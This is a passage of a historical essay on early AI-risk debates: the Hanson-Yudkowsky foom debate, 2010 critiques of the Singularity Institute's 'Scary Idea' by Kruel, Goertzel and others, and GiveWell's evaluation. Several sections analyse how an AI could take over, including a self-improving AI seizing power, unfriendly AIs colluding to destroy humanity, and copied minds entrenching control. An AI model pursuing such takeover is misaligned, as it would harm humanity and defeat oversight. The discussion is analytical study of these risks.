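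MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The participants used "foom" to mean an abrupt leap in an AI's ability. The economist James Miller also contributed, as did Carl Shulman, one of the gatekeepers who had let Yudkowsky out of the AI box.

On 18 November Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should be working out how to make it friendly. He thought their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put this below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Even a 1% chance would justify some research, so Hanson could reject the Institute's main scenario and still think its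 subject worth studying.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky started from what he called optimisation power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging the atoms of a car will almost certainly not produce a vehicle, but an engineer can aim for the few arrangements that would. Natural selection can hit such targets too, but it takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

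Yudkowsky cited the human brain as evidence that small changes can produce such a difference. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their genetic material. He imagined a sceptic who watches the first humans and reasons, quite wrongly, that if they can exchange ideas, chimpanzees will do it 95% as well. He guessed that in the human line one improvement had led to another, such as understanding other minds to language, and language to politics, but he admitted that the fossils could not confirm the order. The comparison does show that ability need not rise in proportion to changes in design. It is weaker evidence about speed, because evolution took millions of years to make the changes.

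Yudkowsky expected an AI to progress faster because it could improve its own ability to make improvements. Cats are a product of natural selection, but they do not redesign how it works. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but they all use much the same brain as the first farmers. Occasionally an invention such as sex or writing has changed how the search for better designs works, and progress has then sped up. He thought an AI that understood its own code could change every part of the process.

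Yudkowsky knew that self-improvement usually stalls. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and it uses the time saved to look for more shortcuts. The second pass brings the total to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%, because each gain is only a fifth of the one before. Lenat's program Eurisko could rewrite even its rules for rewriting rules, but it also stopped improving.

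Yudkowsky compared an AI that keeps improving itself to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. If an AI's improvements have a similar *k*, a small change in its design could determine whether its progress levels off or accelerates explosively. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, since a reactor repeats the same reaction while an AI has to invent something new each time. The analogy made the Transcend Point of 1998 more exact, but he still had no measurement of *k* for any AI, and he attempted the mathematics only several years later.

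To explain why the explosion would stay in one place, Yudkowsky argued that an ordinary company gets nearly all of its progress from outside. If it produces 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% better at producing them, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. An AI doing its own research would keep the whole gain. It would also have little reason to share its improvements, because other AIs would have different designs and might not be able to use them, and people could not install them in their brains at all. He illustrated the choice with made-up payoffs of 10 for an unfriendly AI that trades and 1,000 for one that takes over the universe. The comparison leaves out the chance that a takeover would fail.

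He also pointed out that a distributed takeoff might be no safer. Several unfriendly AIs could trade improvements, reach a compromise, and destroy humanity together. This undercuts the hope that competition among machines would protect people, because competitors protect a third party only if at least one of them has a reason to.

### Hanson's case for a distributed one

Hanson opened the debate by asking readers to imagine they were investors. A company called UberTool plans to develop tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

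Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build better tools for building computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He was right about what computers would become, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse does not make anyone much better at inventing the next mouse, so Engelbart's *k* had been well below 1.

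They disagreed about intelligence in the same way. After Eurisko, Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to give a computer an enormous store of everyday knowledge, entered piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life, but Hanson found his reasons for the change quite plausible. If a mind consists largely of accumulated knowledge and skills, no single discovery will put one project far ahead.

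Hanson saw history as long periods of steady growth broken by a few sudden accelerations: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. On this pattern, the next acceleration could come within a century, and the world economy would then double every week to every month. The earlier transitions differed in how much the pioneers gained over everyone else. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because humans had no way of passing on their better brains to them. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

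Hanson also thought that futurists underestimate how much people depend on one another. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, or a tiny factory that can build anything from raw atoms. But small groups do far better when they trade with the rest of the world. A local takeoff seemed to him to rest on the same fantasy, that a research group could be self-sufficient.

Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first from brain emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain and running a copy on a computer. Experienced AI researchers mostly thought hand-coded AI was many decades away, while trends in technology suggested emulation in roughly two to six decades. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would attract huge investment, and rivals could soon follow because there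 were probably few different ways to emulate a brain. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper through many small savings, and would want to start selling them before it had finished cutting costs.

Shulman thought Hanson had missed what copying would do to politics. A government could scan a few loyal experts, make millions of copies, test them for loyalty, and run them at high speed to improve the technology further. Cartels usually break up because their members want different things, but copies of one person start out wanting the same thing. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He later argued that people can treat any big technology as a total war, and that believing this tends to make it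 true. That is a good reason to discuss a race carefully, but it doesn't show that a frightened government would behave like a profit-seeking company. Much of Hanson's case depends on how companies behave.

### The complaint about untested abstractions

Hanson's deeper objection was to the abstractions Yudkowsky reasoned with. An abstraction leaves out some details of a thing to emphasise others. To work out how hard a hammer strikes, for example, one needs its length and the mass of its head but can ignore its colour. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth and innovation, where thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky had largely developed his himself, few other analysts had adopted them, and nobody had a record of how well they predicted anything.

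Hanson had already tried to test the idea that changes to the process of optimisation matter most in June 2008, when the two men first clashed over the subject. If the idea was right, he reasoned, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with such changes. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted. Farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had, though neither changed the brain. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops.

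Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought to derive such predictions. He was interested in how fast designs improve, which population and output may not reveal. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy can replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves alive, because the supply of rabbits is fixed. He conceded that his theory had many adjustable parameters, and said he tried to use it only for easy questions, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period. Hanson answered that if the theory could not be connected to history, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data for it.

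The wolves are a good reason not to measure progress in design by counting animals. But if the historical record therefore cannot be evidence against the theory, it cannot be strong evidence for it either. Whether one AI will outpace the entire world is also harder to answer than the easy question about the rabbits.

Yudkowsky's general defence was that different problems call for different methods. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand every part of the problem. People planning a project that resembles many earlier ones do better to look at how long those took than to trust their own plan. When something new changes the underlying causes, neither method works, and people can at best reason about those causes and draw loose conclusions where they strongly favour one outcome. He called this the "weak inside view". As an example,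 he repeated his argument against Kurzweil's curves that if minds a million times faster than human engineers designed the chips, progress should outpace Moore's Law.

This example is persuasive, but it supports the part of Yudkowsky's view that Hanson already shared, that machine minds would make growth much faster. To show that one project would capture that growth, Yudkowsky needed conclusions about secrecy and trade, where the case was far less one-sided.

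Hanson's method had limits too. He was extrapolating from about four transitions, and his economic models had passed their tests in a world where people did all the research. But he stated his uncertainty, giving a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern of transitions would not continue. After Hanson and a reader pointed Yudkowsky to a literature on where discoveries come from, he withdrew his claim that economists ignore the question.

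The complaint came up again in a later exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, recorded in *3rd discussion*. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky had relied on "one very powerful abstraction" against Hanson and was doing so again. Ngo thought that such abstractions become much messier in the real world, and that relying on one had led Yudkowsky to expect dramatic jumps with little time in between for people to learn and prepare.

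### A laboratory with a six-month lead

Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI becomes good at AI research. If both are on the same path, with ability doubling every *T* months and a lead of *L* months, then

leader's ability ÷ rival's ability = 2^(*L* ÷ *T*).

If ability doubles once a year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as a follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Hanson himself expected the economy to double every week to every month after the next transition, so his case depends on the leader being unable to grow that fast alone, rather than on growth being slow.

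In his model, the laboratory buys its computers from other companies and takes most of its ideas from other people's research. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, an AI that makes the laboratory's own work 50% faster adds less than two days' progress a year. Its advances also spread as employees change jobs and as customers and competitors study its products. If rivals can copy each advance in a month, its effective lead is one month, however large its head start was. Even if ability doubles every month, the laboratory is only twice as capable as its rivals. It will probably earn more by selling its AI than by hiding it.

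In Yudkowsky's model, the AI does nearly all the research itself, so the laboratory keeps the full benefit of each advance. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the laboratory completes four doublings in a little over five and a half months, and its AI is then 16 times as capable as when it started. The remaining doublings fit into the last days of the sixth month, until the AI reaches the limits of its hardware. By then the rival has only reached the point where the leader began. But if each improvement leads to less than one more of similar size, the process levels off, and the laboratory has only an ordinary head start.

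The two models therefore differ on how much of its own progress the laboratory produces, how quickly its rivals can copy the rest, and whether *k* is above 1. People could in principle measure all three, but in 2008 neither man had done so for any AI project.

A more capable AI would still have to turn its advantage into power. Yudkowsky accepted this for nanotechnology, where a week's lead in self-replicating machines might not be enough because the owner would also have to design weapons or a surveillance system. Shulman asked Hanson for the probability that a secret government project with a six-month lead in emulation would take control of the world. Hanson gave no number, but said the methods of control they had discussed were not remotely sufficient and asked Shulman for his model of how such a regime would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model but would need several more posts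 to explain it.

### The leading laboratories, 2023–2026

The AI industry has since provided some evidence about how long leads last. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, reports in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

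Copying has been fast too. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. A study from October 2025 had found a lag of three months. The one-month difference between the studies is too small to show that the leaders are pulling away.

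These figures support Hanson's claim that information leaks and rivals stay close, and they fit his doubts about compounding advantages. If the best AI gave its owner a growing edge in building the next one, leads should have lengthened as the models improved, but they have become much shorter. However, the figures are for models, and a company can lose first place to its own next release, so part of the change may only be due to more frequent releases. Such an index also cannot show how far ahead a laboratory is with an unreleased model.

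There are also fewer groups at the front of the race than the dozens Hanson pictured. In September 2026 a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta the third-ranked laboratory. A lead that passes among a few companies is still not a local takeoff, but creating a monopoly would take far fewer mergers or government seizures than in Hanson's crowded market.

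Yudkowsky's central claim is harder to test with these data. He predicted an explosion once an AI could do most of the research on its own successors, and people have remained closely involved in that research. A four-month gap would not necessarily reassure him either. In one of his 2008 scenarios, copied minds think ten thousand times faster than people and do almost a year of work in fifty minutes. At that speed, four months would equal more than three thousand years. The short gaps are therefore evidence of how well companies keep secrets while people do much of the work, and only indirect evidence of what would happen once AIs did most of it.

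Companies have sold AI systems at many levels of ability for years, and people have had time to study them. This counts against the sudden jump from "nearly powerless" that Hanson had attributed to Yudkowsky. Anyone who still expects a local takeoff now has to expect it to start from systems that are already powerful and that several companies have.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about the route to machine intelligence. Hanson thought emulation would probably come first and Yudkowsky favoured hand-coded AI, but the leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. Emulation could still arrive within Hanson's range of two to six decades (2028 to 2068), but it will not be the first form of AI to matter to the economy.

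### What the two men said later

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in June 2011. Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists later posts, including Yudkowsky's 2017 post about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. AlphaGo Zero's success counts against the view that an AI always needs a large store of human knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice, which is much harder in science or business.

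Yudkowsky has since said that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued AI would in the debate with Hanson. He counted this as a failure of Hanson's arguments that AI would not scale quickly. He has a good case on the pace of progress, because large general systems improved rapidly without anyone entering everyday knowledge piece by piece, as Lenat had. But the progress came from researchers using more computing power and data, before any AI was redesigning itself alone. It therefore did not match what Yudkowsky's model predicted either, and it does not settle whether one project can get far ahead of the others.

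Hanson continued to stress how many small problems a mind has to solve. In notes on his views published by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, he doubts that people could yet build a machine to handle all the messy problems that an insect handles, even with enough computing power. He also asks people who expect AGI soon whether they would still expect it if they considered only how the field looks from outside. The answer depends on which earlier technologies they compare AGI with, and he and Yudkowsky could not agree on that in 2008.

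## 2010: Supporters and colleagues ask for a written argument

Hanson complained in 2008 that nobody had tested the ideas Yudkowsky used in his reasoning. In 2010, people much closer to the Institute complained that they could not find its reasoning set out in one place. They included a donor, a graduate student who worried about the dangers the Institute warned about, and Ben Goertzel, the Institute's former Director of Research.

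### A donor asks for the numbers

Alexander Kruel, a German who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, gave money to the Institute and promoted it online. In August 2010, he asked in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (Kruel, 2010) how the Institute (SIAI) had reached its conclusions. The case for donating combined a few claims about AI with estimates of probability and value, and he could not tell where the estimates came from. He feared that they supported only one another, like a "castle in the air". No outsider had reviewed the reasoning, yet people were giving considerable sums.

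The first version of Kruel's post listed the claims he felt unable to judge, including the possibility of superhuman AI and advanced nanotechnology, the speed at which AI would develop, and Yudkowsky's fitness to lead the work. Kruel revised the post in January 2011, after more than 500 comments, and called it outdated, but he left its conclusions unchanged.

He also asked why Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not raising the alarm. This was his weakest question, because Vinge had warned of human extinction in 1993 and Hanson had agreed in 2008 that some people should work on making AI friendly. One commenter added that the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one half. Chalmers had not spoken publicly about the subject until the Institute invited him to its 2009 Summit, and he said it carried a stigma. The silence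 of other experts was therefore weak evidence about what they believed.

In the comments, Kruel asked more specifically for someone at the Institute to write down the variables and formulas behind the decision to work on AI, so that others could repeat the calculation. He did not think an answer somewhere among thousands of posts and comments counted as transparency. On 1 November he followed up with a post entitled "What I would like the SIAI to publish". He mainly complained about missing probabilities, but he also asked what evidence could show the Institute to be wrong. Without that, he said, he couldn't tell a sound theory from consistent fiction.

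### "Read the debate"

Yudkowsky was preparing for that year's Summit, so he replied in short notes and asked other readers to find the links. On the speed of self-improvement, he referred Kruel to the long series of posts he and Hanson had written. On nanotechnology, he recommended Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*. He didn't expect scientists to review the Institute's arguments, because they would gain no prestige from reading anything so long. He said Kruel had not read enough to judge the claims for himself.

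He did answer directly about money, saying that a donor should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then give everything to the charity that does the most good per extra dollar. This is sound advice for donors whose gifts are too small to change which charity comes first. But a donor needs the probabilities before using the rule, and Kruel was asking where to get them.

Yudkowsky had at first thought Kruel was looking for an excuse not to help, and he apologised when he learned that Kruel was a donor. Another donor, who wrote under the name Rain, had paid more than 3% of the Institute's running costs that year. Rain thought the Institute would very likely fail but chose it because hardly anyone else was working on the problem. This reasoning was coherent, but Rain had no calculation to show Kruel either.

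One commenter asked whether each step in Yudkowsky's argument was certain enough to make the conclusion nearly certain. If a conclusion needs ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 35% likely. Yudkowsky had told Kruel that several separate lines of reasoning led to an intelligence explosion, and that any one of them would be enough. If three independent arguments each have a 35% chance of being sound, there is about a 73% chance that at least one is. But arguments are not independent if they share a doubtful premise, and much of Yudkowsky's case against Hanson had relied on the same unmeasured *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

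Yudkowsky replied to the commenter that his positive arguments were simple and only the rebuttals were long. He said most of his predictions were "antipredictions", which sound bold only because people start with too narrow an expectation. Telling a lottery player "you will not win" is an example. He then stated the case for expecting unfriendly AI in one sentence: most possible artificial minds are unfriendly, and most intuitively appealing methods of building one will fail.

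Kruel had been asking for an argument this short, and its brevity makes the weak point easy to see. Rain defended the first half by saying that randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a laptop. But factories make millions of laptops because they do not choose matter at random. The argument therefore depends on the second half, which is a claim about how well particular methods work, not an antiprediction, and needs evidence about those methods.

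### Credibility and priorities

A graduate student in pure mathematics, writing as multifoliaterose, wanted more people to think about existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), the student argued that Yudkowsky was putting people off the subject. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite killed him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A listener who cannot check such a claim may hear only a bid for status and dismiss the subject along with the speaker.

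The student concluded that a donation to the Institute probably did more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold their money until its staff became more careful. Carl Shulman thought the Institute's overall effect on public interest was still positive. From their correspondence, the student understood Vassar to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. This was a poor defence, because people who have no time to check an argument are often right to judge it by the speaker's manner.

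Many readers agreed with the student. One said they were exceptionally easy to win over but had still seen "red flags" on LessWrong, including the abuse of a member called Roko, who then left. Another scored the community against published checklists for recognising cults and found an uncomfortable number of matches. Others disputed the scoring and pointed out that cults do not usually upvote their critics.

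Arrogance and vagueness are separate faults. Yudkowsky could have made his argument precise and still sounded arrogant, or toned down his claims without adding any premises. But each fault makes the other worse, because people want proof when someone makes large claims about himself.

In a second post that month, on specificity, the student argued that to show AI deserved priority, the Institute had to compare it numerically with nuclear war and other dangers. The student knew of no such comparison. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence in "one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". The student accepted that AI should come first if this was right, but had found no detailed reasons for that estimate. Some supporters argued that a Friendly AI would deal with all the other dangers. The student answered that if AI was far off, humanity would first have to survive those dangers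 without its help.

The student also warned that the cleverness of the Institute's people was not a reason to trust it. The student's example was Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, whose ideas about how to save humanity the student considered badly misguided.

In February 2014 the student added a note to the first post, writing that it had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The student still considered the concerns legitimate, but wrote that they had mattered less than they seemed to at the time and no longer applied to MIRI. In a similar note on the second post, the student withdrew its criticisms too, but didn't mention whether anyone had since published the comparison.

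### Goertzel assembles the argument himself

After Goertzel wrote about his OpenCog project in 2010, followers of the Institute filled the comments with warnings that he might kill everyone. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had never seen a clear logical argument for the commenters' belief. He offered to revise his essay if anyone sent him a link to one.

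In the full text, published by IEET, he defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He then put together four premises from conversations and from what he had read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
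2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly change into one with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

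Goertzel was too generous in thinking that the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance of a hard takeoff multiplied by the chance that such a takeoff, starting from an AGI without a proof of safety, ends the human race. For the result to reach 90%, each chance would have to be about 95% if they were equal. If a takeoff is only "fairly likely", at 60% for example, the result cannot be higher than 60%, however dangerous takeoffs are. One of Kruel's commenters had argued that speed hardly mattered because the future could also drift away from human values gradually. A supporter could add the chance of such a slow loss of control, but that is a further premise that needs its own defence.

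Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible. But he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would keep a mind from crushing others, though he was no more confident of this than of the opposite.

In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader gave a more practical version of this hope, that an AGI would gain more from endless cooperation with people than from wiping them out. Economists hold that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one and spend the time operating. Other readers replied that the surgeon cannot turn the secretary into a second surgeon, whereas a superintelligence might be able to turn people's atoms into something it found more useful than their work.

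Goertzel rejected the second premise because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. A reader objected that he had misdescribed the worry, which was that programmers would fail to put human values into the machine correctly in the first place, whether or not the values changed afterwards. Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel came close to agreeing when he called human values "nebulous and fuzzy" and said that people mostly know them through practice and empathy rather than anything they could write down. He thought Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition was wonderful science fiction and quite infeasible.

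He could not estimate the odds of the hard takeoff in the third premise. On the fourth premise, he had no strong view on how a takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. He expected the outcome to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experiment. He thought the Institute had shown only that something frightening was possible, not that it was likely.

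### What "provably" means

The Institute wanted a proof of safety before anyone built an AGI, but Goertzel complained that its people rarely explained what "provably" meant. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions hold, and he did not know whether those assumptions had to seem reasonable to most scientists or only to the Institute.

He had several reasons to doubt that such a proof was possible. Physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics, which might make a proof based on the old laws worthless. No proof can rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating everyone. A proof that an AGI will pursue goal *G* is useful only if *G* captures what people mean by safety, and nobody knew how to write that down. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power would be partly unpredictable. His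 own design, GOLEM, might keep its original goal while rewriting itself, but it needed too much computing power to be practical.

The argument about aliens proves too much, because it would also make it pointless to verify an aeroplane's software, which engineers do to remove some dangers, not all of them. The argument from unpredictability is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can prove that a strong chess program will never make an illegal move, even though nobody can predict every move it will make. The problem with *G* is more serious. Unlike "legal move", "safe for humanity" has no exact definition, as Yudkowsky had admitted to Hibbard in 2003. In 2010 the Institute was still asking other researchers to wait for a proof of safety, though it could not define safety.

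One reader supported Goertzel's plan to build weak systems and learn from them. The reader argued that a project with too little rigour ends in disaster, but one with too much takes so long that a less careful rival finishes first, so the safest amount lies somewhere in between. Another proposed isolating a few dozen AGIs, only somewhat more intelligent than the best human researchers, and having them work out the proof for people to check. Others immediately asked how anyone would limit the AGIs' intelligence.

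### The search for a single link

A reader pointed out that the Institute could refute Goertzel's complaint by posting one link to a well-structured argument. People suggested Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 44-page chapter from 2008, and a blog post called "What I Think, If Not Why", which, as its title indicates, leaves out the reasons. Someone else posted a list of links. A critic looked through the chapter, did not find the argument, and concluded on October 31 that no such document existed.

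The critic also could not tell what Yudkowsky meant by calling disaster "the default case". A defender explained that it was what happens unless somebody takes precautions, just as a person who knocks down a beehive without protective clothing gets stung. The defender argued that new software nearly always has faults in its untested parts, so an untested AGI would probably have faults in the part meant to stop it from killing people. The critic answered that on this definition the default for any software company is to ship a program that crashes, but companies test their programs, so the default is a poor guide to what they sell. The phrase had no agreed meaning, and it let people suggest a high probability without stating one.

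Many participants fell back on the weaker claim that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention if it would be bad enough. One reader compared this with the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change. If people are unsure which probability distribution is right and average over many candidates, extreme disasters can remain likely enough to make the expected loss infinite. The writer Jim Manzi had objected that, by this logic, someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the least understood danger. The reader agreed with Manzi that ignorance alone is no reason to spend more. Another replied that concern for future generations can justify spending on small risks without Weitzman's mathematics, but that spending on AI must then be weighed against spending on every other threat to humanity. The mathematics student had asked for that comparison in August.

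### The director agrees

The Institute hired Luke Muehlhauser in September 2011, and he soon became its executive director. As a supporter, he had already argued in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that the Institute would benefit from writing for academics. Goertzel repeated his complaint in letters he and Muehlhauser exchanged between January and March 2012 (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, 2012).

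He said that Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member, had promised him a rigorous argument after the 2010 essay but had not delivered it. He also described a class he taught at Rutgers University that year, with Anna Salamon of the Institute as a guest. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody planned to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully. She replied that the risk was still not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

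If Goertzel remembers correctly, she moved from "almost sure" to "not zero" without defending the first claim. He said he had been through much the same conversation with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Anissimov and others over many years. He asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit it was an intuition.

Muehlhauser answered, "I have the same complaint." He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. When Holden Karnofsky later sent him a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute had not answered even the mistaken criticisms in clear argumentative writing.

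Goertzel was vague too. He said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a "stupid" goal because it was out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser said he had no idea what this meant, since a machine can be very good at reaching a goal that people find worthless. Goertzel then explained that an intelligent system that could revise its goals based on experience would be very unlikely to end up with this one. This prediction is definite and could be tested on simpler systems. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for it, but said the Institute had none for the opposite view either, although it paid people to look for one.

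### Four steps in a comment

Below the dialogue, a commenter found it strange that people kept calling the argument unwritten, and wrote it out:

1. A hard takeoff will quickly make an AI enormously powerful.
2. During the takeoff its goals will become fixed.
3. Unless those goals include everything that matters to people, the results will be horrible.
4. Human values are not a natural category, so an AI will almost certainly not arrive at them unless someone programs them in precisely.

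The commenter thought only the first step was speculative. Another reader replied that the second was open to question and that nobody had supported the third or fourth with strong technical arguments. Many philosophers and scientists expect an intelligent mind to recognise moral truths, as Yudkowsky once did.

A third reader pointed out that Goertzel was not working on random AIs, and reasoned that he had to believe one of two things. Either human values act like the bottom of a valley, so that an AI that starts with roughly the right goals moves towards exactly the right ones, or the range of acceptable goals is so wide that a near miss is good enough. This is a better statement of the disagreement than anything in Goertzel's essay or the Institute's replies to it. Goertzel's plan to raise an AGI with care seems to rely on the first possibility, and it has the same weakness as Hibbard's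 comparison of an AI with a baby.

### Missing or scattered?

Some parts of the argument existed in 2010, but a reader had to know where to look. Other parts were missing.

| Step | Where a reader could find it in 2010 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI may improve itself very quickly | The debate with Hanson; Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | A measurement of *k*, or another basis for a probability |
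| Intelligence does not make a mind's goals good | Yudkowsky's 2008 posts about his own change of mind | An answer to people who expect intelligence to bring empathy |
| Builders who try to give an AI good goals will probably fail | The reply to Hibbard about smiling mannequins; posts on the complexity of values | A reason to think failure likely, and not just possible, for careful builders |
| A proof of safety would prevent this | Statements that the Institute was looking for one | A definition of safety, the assumptions and the proof |
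| AI should receive money before other dangers | Remarks in comments | A comparison in numbers |

The first three steps were mostly scattered. One LessWrong reader found Goertzel's four premises "completely congruent" with what the site had been teaching, so Goertzel had not invented them. Yudkowsky's mannequins answer Goertzel's point about random minds by showing how a well-meaning builder could choose a goal that only looks friendly, but Goertzel would have had to find this reply in a 2003 mailing-list argument. The reply supports the claim that such a builder could fail, while the Scary Idea requires that the builder will almost certainly fail. Nobody in these exchanges produced an argument leading from the first claim to the second, and Muehlhauser, who had good reason to look for one, had not found it either.

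The argument was also hard to criticise because it was scattered. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version did not mention a takeoff, the four-step version in the comment began with one, and another supporter thought the speed of AI hardly mattered. If a critic refuted one version, supporters could always reply that the real argument was somewhere else.

*AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series on LessWrong, recommends just three core readings to newcomers: Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a 2010 paper by Chalmers, and an article that Muehlhauser wrote with Salamon after joining the Institute. When Kruel asked his question, the Institute could have offered him only Yudkowsky's chapter as its own work.

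## 2011–2012: GiveWell's evaluation

Kruel had asked in 2010 how a donor could check the Institute's claims. GiveWell does such checks for donors, and its readers kept asking it to evaluate the Institute. Holden Karnofsky took on the job, at first mostly in his own time.

He had met people from Yudkowsky's circle in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. As he recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he thought the danger of advanced AI deserved more serious attention than it was getting, but he didn't feel qualified to judge the Institute's ideas. Hardly any experts endorsed them, and he took this as a sign that the experts knew of strong arguments against them. In 2011 he began to look for those arguments himself.

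### The February 2011 interview

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's Fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, corrected the notes of the conversation. According to the notes, the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. The Fellows programme, which brought people in to work with the staff for a few months, cost about $15,000 a month. The Singularity Summit made a small profit.

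Little of this money went directly into designing an AI. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood topics such as diet. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic publications. Some staff and Fellows worked on theory, including how a program could keep rewriting its own code without losing its overall goal. The interviewees described all this as groundwork for a team that would one day build a Friendly AI, at a cost of several million dollars a year. They had no immediate plans for more money.

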